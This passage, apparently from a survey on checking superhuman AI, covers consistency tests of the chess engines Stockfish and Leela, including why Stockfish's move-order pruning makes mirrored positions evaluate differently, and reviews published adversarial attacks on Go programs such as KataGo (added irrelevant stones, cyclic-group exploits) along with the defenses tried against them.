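Stockfish with its network had gaps above 0.5 after 1.1% of its recommended moves, compared with 0.03% for Leela, but this doesn't show that Stockfish is far less consistent, because the gaps are on different scales. Both scales run from -1 to 1. The researchers used Stockfish's own formula to convert its centipawns into probabilities of a win, draw and loss, then subtracted the probability of a loss from that of a win. The formula rounds a win to 100% once it is likely enough, whereas Leela's evaluation is 1 only when it has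 found a forced mate.

Stockfish's formula is also so steep in the middle that the difference between +0.50 and +1.50 counts as a gap of 0.85 in the 2026 version. Version 15.1 had different constants but the same kind of curve.

The large gaps don't show that Stockfish's probabilities are poorly calibrated, although Fluri and colleagues also treat them as evidence of this. Calibration concerns averages over many positions, which can be right even when particular evaluations conflict. Stockfish's formula also predicts the results of Fishtest games, in which the engine searches far more than 81,000 nodes a move.

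Comparing checks within one engine is safer than comparing engines. Leela failed the recommended-move check about fifty times as often as the mirror check, but Stockfish failed the two almost equally often. Searching fifty times as many nodes cut the old formula's rotation failures from 25.9% to 3.7%, but its mirror failures only from 25.8% to 16.4%. Researchers disagree about whether these mirror failures are faults, as the next section explains.

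### Were 400 nodes enough?

In an online discussion of the paper, a chess player objected that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman at such low node counts, and that it might not be superhuman even at 1,600 nodes. Leela's tournament successes come from far larger searches. If the tested version played only as well as a strong human, its contradictions would be weak evidence about superhuman engines.

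One of the researchers replied by citing a test that estimated a 2021 version of Leela at roughly 3000 Elo with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000. The best human players are rated a little above 2800. Contributors to Leela had also said that newer versions were probably superhuman with only 20 nodes. After a private exchange, the player agreed that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with hundreds of nodes, though probably not with one.

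Later networks make the original doubt look even weaker. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, one of Leela's transformer networks, as playing at grandmaster level without search. However, BT4 is stronger than the network tested in 2023. The match that the paper reports, five wins in five games against a player rated above 2100, is also far from enough to prove grandmaster strength.

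The player also pointed out that, in one of the mirrored examples, a similar version of Leela on a home computer found the winning rook move in both positions after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. Anyone who analyzes a game seriously will search at least that long. The published failure rates therefore describe quick evaluations, and the scaling results suggest that large gaps are much rarer in ordinary analysis.

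The player could not reproduce some of the other examples on their computer. On a pawnless board, for instance, the player's version gave the winning check a high evaluation within 125 nodes. The researcher replied that a particular pair of positions may not cause trouble in another version, but that early trials with other setups had suggested similar results overall. They had not yet run a proper experiment to confirm this.

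### Are pawnless boards fair?

Leela learns from games, and a random board with eight pieces and no pawns may be unlike anything in its training data. The player suspected that such boards had inflated the failure rates. The researcher replied that only the rotation check used generated boards and the scaling results came entirely from master-level games.

This answers the objection for the other three checks, but not for rotations. The contradictions on pawnless boards are real, even though the positions look odd. But their frequency is weak evidence of how often contradictions occur in positions from actual games, and the same applies to everything the genetic algorithm found. The choice of eight pieces was also a slight drawback, because with seven or fewer the researchers could have looked up the game value in a tablebase and seen which evaluation was wrong.

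### Do rare failures matter?

A gap above 0.5 after 0.03% of recommended moves sounds negligible, but a game contains many moves. If Leela plays 40 moves and each has that failure rate independently, the chance of at least one such gap is

1 - 0.9997^40 ≈ 1.2%

or about one game in 84. Not every gap is a blunder, since the evaluation can also jump because the first search was too pessimistic. With 3,200 nodes, the chance falls below 0.4%. For a player who wants to win games, that is a minor problem. It is more serious for somebody who relies on the evaluation of one particular position, since nothing in the number itself reveals that it is one of the bad ones.

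Fluri and colleagues used chess mainly to study how people could judge AI systems that surpass them in other areas. They chose it because engines were already superhuman, an engine's individual decisions are hard to judge, and even an amateur can verify that two positions are equivalent. They argue that rare but severe errors are a reason not to rely on a superhuman system's individual decisions when the stakes are high.

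### No repeats on newer networks

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on Leela's newer networks. Fluri and colleagues published their paper in June 2023 and last revised it that October. Since then, Leela has moved from convolutional networks to transformers. Monroe and colleagues found that a transformer made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger than a convolutional network of about the same size, but they did not measure consistency.

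Stronger networks are probably more consistent at a given number of nodes, but how much more is unknown. *UniMaia* describes an input in which the board is still turned toward the player to move, so mirroring should remain the easiest check to pass.

The closest later work, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), applied reflections and rotations to test language models that evaluate chess positions. It kept a pair of positions only if Stockfish's depth-10 evaluations of them differed by no more than 80 centipawns and 0.05 in winning probability. This filter removes the pairs on which Stockfish's evaluations differ most, so the experiment can't reveal Stockfish's errors. In 349 of the 500 reflected pairs, the reflection also removed castling rights, so the two positions were not strictly equivalent.

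## Why Stockfish evaluates mirrored positions differently

Méndez and colleagues also used depth 10 when they ran consistency checks on Stockfish 15 in 2023, with more than 40,000 positions. They tried the color mirror, the left-right reflection, the reflection across a long diagonal for positions without pawns, and the recommended-move check. They also tried replacing a piece with a stronger one, a check that even a perfect engine can fail. Stockfish failed every check often enough for them to conclude that their tool had found issues in the best engine available. They didn't know the cause, but guessed that the program searches the moves in a different order on the two boards.

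Martin and colleagues suspected that the failures came more from the choice of test than from Stockfish. They first repeated the experiment with the same code, positions, Stockfish version and search depth, and got nearly the same failure rates. With tolerances of 10 centipawns and 0.05, 30.93% of the color-mirrored pairs failed, and 10.48% still failed when the tolerances were raised to 100 centipawns and 0.5. In the pairs that still failed, the evaluations were more than a pawn apart, and either they favored opposite sides or one was more than three times the other.

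Repeated runs on a single thread gave identical results, but evaluations from different builds of the same version can differ by a few centipawns, which matters when the difference between a pair's evaluations is close to the tolerance. Méndez and colleagues had counted four failures in the sixth game of the 2021 world championship match between Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi. Martin and colleagues found one with Stockfish 15 and none with Stockfish 16.

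### Real games and deeper searches

Only about 600 of the original positions came from real games. The others were random arrangements, endings and checkmate problems. Martin and colleagues objected that players and programmers care mainly about positions that occur in games, and that a depth of 10 plies is only five moves, which a club player can calculate. Stockfish's *General terms* notes that depth only counts search rounds, so the comparison with a club player is loose, but serious analysis does go deeper than 10.

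They then varied the depth, the positions and the version. The table gives the average change in the failure rate over all the tolerances they tried, in percentage points:

| Change | Color mirror | Left-right reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original positions, greater depth (15 or 20) | +6.9 | -1.9 |
| Real positions only, depth 20 | -7.7 | -6.9 |
| Original positions, depth 10, Stockfish 16 | -3.7 | -0.9 |

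The researchers had expected deeper searches to agree more often, so the +6.9 surprised them. With more depth, color-mirror failures became more common on the original positions, and depth clearly helped only on positions from real games. At depth 10, switching to real positions had changed the size of the gaps more than the number of failures. Small gaps were more common and large ones much rarer. About 1% of pairs failed at the loosest tolerances, down from about 10% with the original positions.

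A larger sample contained 21,000 positions from Lichess games, taken at moves 10, 20, 30 and 40, with players ranging from amateurs to top grandmasters. At depth 20, the left-right reflection test failed 3.4% of the time on average, and hardly ever when the absolute tolerance was above 30 centipawns.

Strong players start to care about a change in evaluation at roughly 30 centipawns. Martin and colleagues interviewed titled players and asked what change they would consider significant. One answered that 30 centipawns can matter in a quiet Italian Game and that 40 or 50 is critical in the Grünfeld Defense. Another said that even a loss of 500 centipawns can be acceptable in chaotic positions, because a human may not find the moves that the evaluation depends on.

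Evaluations of a single position can be erratic in ways these averages don't show. With tolerances of 25 centipawns and 0.25, the Carlsen position and its mirror image failed at nine of the depths from 2 to 30: 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 20, 22 and 24. The two evaluations agreed at every depth from 12 to 19, disagreed at depth 20 (+0.66 and -2.17), agreed at depth 21, and disagreed again at depth 22.

Martin and colleagues also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, with no depth limit. In every case they found a depth beyond which the pair no longer failed, and they concluded that such a depth always exists. The test can't establish this, because the Carlsen search would also have seemed settled if it had been stopped at depth 19. Even if all 200 pairs had settled, up to about 1.5% of such positions could behave differently without one appearing in the sample.

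### Where the order comes from

A chess program has to list the legal moves in some order. Stockfish numbers the squares row by row from a1 to h8 and goes through the pieces of each kind in that order. If White has knights on c3 and f3, the c3 knight's moves come first. After a left-right reflection, the knight from f3 is on c3, so its moves come first.

The color mirror has a similar effect on rows. Of two white knights on c3 and d5, the one on c3 comes first. In the mirror image they are black knights on c6 and d4, and the one on d4 comes first.

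Stockfish adjusts this order by starting with the best move from an earlier search of the same position, if it has one, and sorting the others using records of which moves have worked well so far. But when a new analysis begins, these records hold no results yet. Stockfish's 2025 code fills each record with a single starting value, so many quiet moves start out tied and the order of the list can decide which is searched first.

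Chess programmers already knew about this effect. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Color Flipping* explains that a search may score a position and its color-swapped mirror image differently because the program may go through the pieces in a different order. It compares this to the butterfly effect, in which a small initial difference grows into a large one.

Plain alpha-beta search returns the same evaluation regardless of the order in which it searches moves, so the cause has to be a riskier shortcut than the alpha-beta pruning Martin and colleagues use to illustrate the effect. One example is forward pruning, as the Chessprogramming wiki calls it, which skips moves that merely look bad.

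### A tree with three moves

Suppose that White has three quiet moves, A, B and C, and Black has two replies to each:

| Move | Evaluation right after the move | Evaluations after Black's replies | Value after the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.5 and 1.9 | 1.5 |

C is the best move, but this becomes clear only after Black has replied. A plain alpha-beta search two plies deep finds the score of 1.5 whatever order it tries the moves in. It has to evaluate all six final positions if it tries them in the order A, B, C, but only four in the order C, B, A, because once C has scored 1.5, one reply is enough to reject each of the other moves.

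The program now takes a shortcut by searching the first two moves to the full two plies but the third to only one. If the third move scores better than the best move so far, the program searches it again to full depth.

In the order A, B, C, the full searches give 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. The shortened search of C stops right after the move and returns 0.0, which is less than 0.3, so the program doesn't search C again and the position gets 0.3. In the order C, B, A, the program searches C fully and finds 1.5. The shortened search of A returns 0.4, which is less than 1.5, so the position gets 1.5.

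Suppose A, B and C are moves by knights on b3, d3 and g3. The program lists them from left to right, as A, B, C. When the board is mirrored left to right, these knights stand on g3, e3 and b3, so the program lists the moves as C, B, A. It then gives one board 0.3 and the other 1.5, although every individual evaluation in the tree is the same on both.

One more ply would remove the difference. The shortened search of C would then include Black's replies and return 1.5, so the program would search C again in full. But a deeper search also reaches new positions, where the shortened searches of other late moves may be one ply too short. The difference can therefore disappear at one depth and return at the next, as it did for the Carlsen position.

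Evaluations of a position and its mirror image can match and both be wrong. In a row of five moves, the middle one is third from either end. If that move's strength shows only after a reply, the program underrates it on both boards and returns the same wrong number for each.

### The rules in Stockfish's code

Stockfish has several rules of this kind. The ones below come from Stockfish's search code from 2022, the year of version 15. One sets the limit after which Stockfish skips quiet moves:

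limit = (3 + d²) / (2 - i), rounded down

Here d is the number of plies left, and i is 1 if the position is improving and 0 if it isn't. A position is normally improving if its evaluation is higher than at the same player's previous turn. With two plies left and no improvement, the limit is 7/2, rounded down to 3, so Stockfish skips quiet moves after the third move. If a quiet move comes third on one board and fifth on the other, Stockfish may search it on the first board and skip it on the second.

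Stockfish doesn't use this rule for the moves in the original position, or when the player to move has only a king and pawns. It also doesn't apply the rule while every move it has tried loses by force. Otherwise it might report a forced mate without checking the only defense.

Another rule makes the search of later moves shallower. For move number m, and outside the main line, the basic reduction on one thread is approximately

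r = (R(d) × R(m) + 1463) / 1024, rounded down

where R(n) is 20.81 × ln(n), also rounded down. In a position that isn't improving, Stockfish adds one more ply if R(d) × R(m) is above 1010. With ten plies left, R(10) is 47. For the fourth move, R(4) is 28 and the formula gives 2, plus the extra ply, for a reduction of 3. For the twentieth move, R(20) is 62 and the reduction is 5. Other rules then adjust these figures.

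These rules also affect each other. When a quiet move turns out well, Stockfish raises the move's recorded score, so in other positions it searches that move earlier and reduces its search depth less. To avoid overlooking repetitions, the 2022 code also scores a draw one internal unit above or below zero, depending on whether the number of nodes searched so far is odd or even. The two searches can therefore score the same draw differently once their node counts differ.

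The 2025 code has the same limit on quiet moves, so move order must still matter in more recent versions. Martin and colleagues measured only versions 15 and 16, and the network and many details of the search have changed since, so the effect may now be larger or smaller.

### Forcing the same order

To test whether move order causes the differences, Martin and colleagues changed the part of Stockfish that lists the moves. One modified version sorts the list by the number Stockfish uses internally to encode each move. The other, for reflected boards, translates each move back to the original board before sorting. The two searches then start with corresponding moves in the same order. For example, if c3-c4 comes first on the original board, f3-f4 comes first on its left-right reflection.

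They counted a difference as explained by move order if it fell to exactly zero. The means and medians below are in pawns:

| Check | Positions | Depth | Mean difference | Median difference | Explained by move order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color mirror | random | 10 | 3.23 | 0.10 | 95.4% |
| Color mirror | random | 20 | 3.66 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Color mirror | Lichess | 10 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 64.5% |
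| Color mirror | Lichess | 20 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 4.9% |
| Left-right | random | 10 | 2.91 | 0.09 | 95.4% |
| Left-right | random | 20 | 3.63 | 0 | 9.7% |
| Left-right | Lichess | 10 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 67.8% |
| Left-right | Lichess | 20 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 5.4% |

The Lichess positions in this experiment had no castling rights, so the left-right reflection was a valid check.

At depth 10, this is strong evidence, because a single change removed nearly all the differences on random positions and about two thirds of those on Lichess positions. At depth 20, the same change removed very few. Martin and colleagues point out that about half of the depth-20 differences count as explained if evaluations less than 0.4 pawns apart are treated as equal. This is hard to interpret, because more than half of the Lichess pairs differed by 0.06 pawns or less before the change.

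Move order may still matter at depth 20 despite the low figures, because a difference counts only if it vanishes completely, and any remaining asymmetry can grow in a long search. One possible source of asymmetry is the transposition table, which has limited space. A position and its mirror image get unrelated places in it, so a full table overwrites different results in the two searches. A search to depth 10 uses little of the table, but one to depth 20 may fill much of it if the table is small. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and there may be others.

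So move order is the main cause at depth 10 and part of the cause at depth 20. It probably explains the conflict in the Carlsen position, which appeared at depth 20, but the sorting results don't establish this.

Martin and colleagues also give separate figures for "stable" positions, which they define as positions whose evaluation didn't change under the symmetry. By that definition all the differences should be zero, but the mean at depth 20 is as high as 1.40. Perhaps these differences appeared only after the sorting, in which case forcing the same order would also create some disagreements. The paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

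### Mates found on only one board

The means in the table rise slightly from depth 10 to depth 20 while the medians fall, because a few differences are enormous. In more than 3% of the random positions, the two evaluations were at least 100 pawns apart, and in every such case Stockfish had found a forced mate on one board but not on the other. Those positions add more than 3 pawns to the mean, which is 3.66 for the color mirror. The same thing happened in 0.4% of the Lichess positions, which accounts for at least 0.4 pawns of their mean of 0.56.

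Stockfish's shortcuts explain why this can happen. A mating line may begin with a quiet move or a sacrifice that looks bad. Stockfish searches that move deeply and finds the mate if it comes early in the move list, but if it comes late, the shortened search may end before the mate. Forcing the same move order in both positions brought the difference in evaluation below 0.4 pawns in about 45% of the random cases and 60% of the Lichess cases. About 2% of all random positions and 0.2% of all Lichess positions remained unexplained.

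A difference of 100 pawns is usually less serious than it sounds. In a sample of the unexplained positions, Martin and colleagues mostly found very high scores. If Stockfish reports mate on one board and +9.00 on the other, both evaluations indicate a certain win, and a player would hardly notice the difference. The mean difference therefore depends mostly on the number the researchers assign to a mate, so it is a poor measure of how badly Stockfish contradicts itself. Converting both evaluations to expected scores before comparing them would give a better measure.

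### A feature or a fault?

Martin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are "a feature, not a bug". A search that takes shortcuts has to try some moves before others. A patch could make the move order symmetric, but they consider it unnecessary because no order is better than another at shallow depths, so the patch would use computing time without making Stockfish stronger. Mathieu Acher, one of the four researchers, adds in *Metamorphic Testing, Reproducibility, and a Curious Chess Engine Mystery* that the patch would also complicate the code.

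An engine can be designed to generate moves in the same order for a position and its color mirror. The Chessprogramming wiki describes programs that flip the board and swap the colors after every move, so that they only ever generate moves for White. Another design keeps a normal and a flipped board and updates both. With either design, a left-right reflection would still change the order.

For the Stockfish developers, this is a good argument, because they judge changes by whether the engine wins more games, and a slower engine with more consistent evaluations would probably win fewer. Martin and colleagues found only one short discussion of the original study among Stockfish's developers and users, and no resulting code changes.

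The argument is weaker for someone who wants to know whether a particular evaluation is right. A failed mirror check proves an error whatever the cause, even at depth 10, which Martin and colleagues suggest may produce "false violations". They have shown that many of these errors are small, that large ones are rare in real games at depth 20, and that a longer search usually removes them. These findings are reassuring about Stockfish's average quality and are a reason not to report every failure to the developers.

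The Carlsen position, the main example from Martin and colleagues, comes from a real game, and Stockfish evaluates it and its mirror image differently at depth 20, a depth people use. Martin and colleagues still write that they found no evidence of discrepancies in realistic positions at large depths. Acher takes the example more seriously. He writes that many of the discrepancies at depth 10 are debatable, but that this one "stands out" and that the evaluations should be identical at depth 20.

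A symmetric patch would be a poor remedy even if it had no other drawbacks, because the two searches would take the same shortcuts in the same places and so make the same mistakes. In the Carlsen position, Stockfish might then have shown +0.66 and -0.66, or +2.17 and -2.17. Either pair would have passed the check, even though at least one of them would have been wrong. The difference in move order makes the mirrored search a partly independent test of the original evaluation, and the patch would remove that independence.

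Players can check an evaluation with Stockfish's debugging command "flip", which replaces the current position with its color-swapped mirror image. If the two evaluations of a quiet position differ by more than a few tenths of a pawn, it's worth searching longer before trusting either.

Programmers can use the same comparison to look for bugs. The Chessprogramming wiki recommends flipping a tactical test position and comparing how long the engine takes to solve each version. Some difference is normal, but if one version takes many times longer, the programmer should log both searches and find where they first differ.

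## Go programs misled by irrelevant stones and encircling groups

Mirrored chess positions are equivalent by the rules. Players also treat positions as equivalent when they differ only in something that doesn't matter. Such pairs are easy to make in Go, because adding a stone to an area that is already decided usually changes nothing. Researchers have found that one or two such stones can severely distort a strong program's evaluation. They have also found a shape that KataGo misjudges so badly that it loses to a program most amateurs can beat.

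### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 points of the board. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty, then removes all its stones from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a group dead if it can't avoid capture.

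A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under one common scoring method, each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that only their stones surround (their territory). White gets extra points for moving second, usually including a half point that rules out draws. An evaluation can therefore be a single number from 0 to 1, the probability of winning.

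### Stones worth no more than a pass

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for positions where one or two extra stones mislead a program. They call a stone meaningless if it does no more for its owner than a pass would. Let V(P) be a careful estimate of the winning probability in position P, and let P + stone be the same position with the stone added and the same player to move. The stone is meaningless if

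|V(P) - V(P + stone)| ≤ 0.1

The researchers also required the stone to lie inside territory that clearly belongs to one side.

The rules don't guarantee that two such positions have the same game value. The proof for mirror images requires the legal moves to correspond one to one, but here they don't because the new stone occupies a point and may take a liberty from a neighboring group. Even a stone on the far side of the board can matter if it blocks a group's escape.

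Lan and colleagues therefore used an "examiner" as a judge. This was a large KataGo network with a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 visits per position, many more than they gave the programs under attack. The added stones might mislead the examiner too, especially when the target was also KataGo. To reduce this risk, the researchers also played the examiner's best move from the original position in the altered one and evaluated the result. If this gave the player a higher winning probability than the examiner's direct evaluation of the altered position, they used the higher figure, because a position is worth at least as much as any move available in it.

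### How the attack works

The attack starts from the record of a finished game and tries to find one position in it where the target program goes wrong:

1. Start at the final position and work backwards.
2. Skip any position where the target's evaluation is more than 0.15 from the examiner's, because the target is already wrong there.
3. List the meaningless stones of each color.
4. Add one of them, plus a pass to keep the same player to move. If no single stone works anywhere in the game, try adding one stone of each color.
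5. Count a success if the target's new evaluation is at least 0.5 from the examiner's, while the examiner's own evaluation has changed by no more than 0.1.

An average game offers about 600,000 altered positions, far too many for the examiner to search. But a simple inequality rules out most of them. Write P′ for the altered position and v for the target's evaluation. In any successful attack,

|v(P′) - V(P)| ≥ |v(P′) - V(P′)| - |V(P′) - V(P)| ≥ 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4

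The left-hand side doesn't contain V(P′), so the program can calculate it without running the examiner on the altered position.

Suppose the examiner evaluates the original position at 0.90. If the target rates an altered version at 0.60, the difference is 0.30 and the program discards that version. If the target rates another version at 0.35, the difference is 0.55, so the examiner searches that position. If the search returns 0.88, the target is off by 0.53 and the attack has succeeded.

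The inequality removed more than 99% of the candidates. An attack on KataGo's network needed an average of 6,152 network evaluations per game but only 68 searches by the examiner.

### Wrong in every game

The researchers attacked four Go programs on 99 games played by top programs and professionals. Leela Zero is a Go program, separate from Leela Chess Zero. The table gives the share of games with at least one successful attack on the network's evaluation, without search:

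| Program | One stone, error ≥ 0.5 | Up to two stones, error ≥ 0.5 | Up to two stones, error ≥ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 94% |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 84% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 87% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In every game, one or two irrelevant stones were enough to move KataGo's evaluation from within 0.15 of the examiner's to at least 0.5 away from it. With that threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.9, nearly the whole scale, the attack still succeeded in 62% of games.

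As with the genetic search for chess failures, these percentages don't measure how often the network is wrong, because finding one bad position among hundreds of thousands counted as a success.

KataGo, the strongest program, beats Leela Zero more than 99% of the time when both use 800 visits, yet Leela Zero's evaluations were harder to upset. But KataGo was the hardest to mislead into a serious mistake. Lan and colleagues got it to play a move that cost at least 0.7 in winning probability in 82% of games, compared with 88% to 93% for the other programs. This fits the earlier point that a program must rank moves well to win but doesn't need accurate evaluations.

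Search helps, but a small search doesn't help much. The researchers tested KataGo with different numbers of visits on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, had played against itself:

| Visits | Evaluation off by at least 0.5 | Move that costs at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

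The last row is a rough estimate, since 58% of 19 games is only 11 games. (The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves, but the detailed results give 68%.) The rates were falling quickly when the test stopped at 50 visits, and people who analyze games with KataGo normally use far more visits.

### What amateurs could verify

In one of the 19 games, KataGo with 50 visits correctly chose E1, which kills many of White's stones. After the researchers added two stones at the edges of the board, it chose E11, which saves four Black stones but lets those White stones live, even though an amateur can see that E1 is better.

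To find out how often this is true, Lan and colleagues showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu (a good club player) to 5 dan (a strong amateur). The amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples and accepted the other 10% after longer thought and discussion. In one of the harder examples, the extra stone gained a little territory, but not enough to affect who would win.

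The amateurs also judged the programs' bad moves, given the original good move as a hint. They could confirm all the mistakes that networks made without search, but only 70% of those made with search. Search removes the most obvious blunders, and the ones that remain are harder for a human to recognize.

The amateurs' judgment is important because it is independent of any network, while the examiner and one of the targets were both KataGo. For the evaluation attacks, that judgment is nearly enough on its own. If a person can see that the stones change nothing, the network's two evaluations contradict each other, regardless of the examiner's estimate.

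### The last move played

Many of the attacks on move choice worked because the networks rely too heavily on the last move. Like Leela's chess network, these networks receive recent positions as part of their input, so the meaningless stones appear there as the latest moves. In the E1 example, KataGo's network finds the right move even without search if the last move in its input is a White stone at E3, close to the fight.

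Lan and colleagues tried to make the network less vulnerable by averaging its move probabilities over two histories that reach the same board in different orders. For KataGo's network, this lowered the success rate of attacks on move choice from 84% to 58% when they added one stone, and from 100% to 89% when they added up to two. This is another case where averaging over equivalent inputs reduces errors.

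*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) objects that the altered positions are unrealistic, since the history implies that KataGo has just chosen a seemingly poor move. It adds that an attacker who could force KataGo to play particular moves would have easier ways to win. This is a good objection to claims that someone could beat KataGo this way. It matters less for judging whether KataGo's evaluations are correct, because people do analyze positions containing wasted moves, and the correct evaluation doesn't depend on whether a strong player would have made them.

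### Losing by passing

Wang and colleagues wanted an opponent that could beat KataGo using only legal moves from the start of the game. They trained a program against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The program learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play Go well.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them. The computer rules in this experiment leave every uncaptured stone on the board, so a few stray enemy stones can spoil a large territory. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and its lead at 135 points on average, but it lost by an average of 86 points.

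Lan and colleagues replied that this isn't how Go players normally decide a game, and that KataGo would win under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues pointed out that KataGo had trained and was playing under these rules. They then stopped KataGo from passing early, which defeated the attacker completely, and trained a new one. The new attacker wins by capturing stones, so the objection about scoring doesn't apply.

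### The encircling group

The second attacker uses a cyclic group, which is a group of stones that connects back to itself in a loop. The attacker first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form the loop. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures all of it at once, which is usually enough to win the game.

The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. It lost to one of the researchers, a novice, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server its rank was about 17 kyu, which is beginner level.

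For most of a game that it goes on to lose, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly before settling on a loss. The attacker's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

A Go expert on the research team analyzed one such game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage by then. The attacker began to build its small "dead" group at move 20 and began the encirclement, which took more than 100 moves, at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its loop with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move.

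A person can see the danger because the loop, like any other group, needs two eyes, a connection to safety or enough liberties to win the fight. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network miscounts liberties. Information about a group spreads through the network from stone to stone. In a loop, it can come back to where it started, and the network may then count the same liberties again and judge the group very safe. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu adds that KataGo consistently fails when there is a large loop but solves similar problems without one.

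An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that the loop itself is responsible. They changed the color of a single stone in a position from a real game, which broke the loop but left the best moves and the safety of every group unchanged. The score changed by at most one point, not enough to affect who was winning. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two boards very differently.

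### A conflict and a lost game

The one-stone experiment and the attack by Lan and colleagues both produce conflicting evaluations, which show that at least one is wrong without anyone having to play the game out. The cyclic attacker instead reveals the error in a single evaluation by continuing the game until it captures KataGo's stones.

However, a lost game doesn't prove that every earlier evaluation was wrong. Before move 189 in the game above, KataGo could still have won, so a high estimate was right about the game value. It was badly wrong as a forecast of the result against this opponent, since KataGo lost nearly all such games. It may have been a fair forecast for KataGo against itself, because a copy with the same blind spot might never try to capture the loop.

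Once KataGo has missed its last chance to save the loop, a high estimate is wrong about the game value too. Wang and colleagues found that this point came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture in 25 of the attacker's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 wins by an earlier attacker against KataGo with 1,600 visits. The later, stronger attacker seems to have learned to set traps that take longer to close, so that KataGo has to search further ahead.

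Longer searches correct some of these errors. In ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

Rotating the board would probably not reveal the problem, because a rotated loop is still a loop. The recommended-move check can reveal it, but often only when KataGo's estimate drops sharply just before the capture, too late to save the game.

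### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023 the original attacker almost never won, even against the network without search. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved networks. The retrained attacker used a slightly different loop and won 47% of games with KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move.

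Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense again and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from combining information from small neighborhoods. They then trained new attackers against each defense. The table gives results for KataGo with 65,536 visits per move, including a figure for the December 2023 network from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research:

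| Defense | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 network | 27% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 network | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The first two rows involve different attackers, so they don't show that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May. The nine rounds did give some protection. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when that program used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096.

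All three defenses worked much better against old attacks than new ones. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo with a modest search won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained on. The next attacker then changed the size or position of the loop, or the stones inside it. To a human these are minor variations with the same solution, but KataGo's training didn't carry over from one to the next.

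The transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn what is wrong with how it judges groups. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

They also found a "gift attack" that doesn't rely on loops. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits, but won less often against longer searches.

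*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network, trained on human games, that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This design gave better results on a narrower test, reducing the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24% on 24 recorded games by the cyclic attacker. But the attacker in a recorded game can't adapt to a new network, and KataGo's defenses had also held up well until someone trained a new attacker.

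According to *Extra Networks*, a page on KataGo's website, training to fix blind spots and particular misevaluations continued through 2025, and Go networks in general are weaker in positions with very large groups or races to capture. By August 2026 KataGo had released its own transformer networks. The game-review service AI Sensei, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights at the same number of visits.

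Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained cyclic attacker. They may well be harder to beat, since they are stronger and Wu has had years to collect examples of the problem. But neither their greater strength nor their new design is good evidence that the problem is gone. KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the first attacker beat it, and an earlier transformer had the same weakness.

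## Checking evaluations against exact answers

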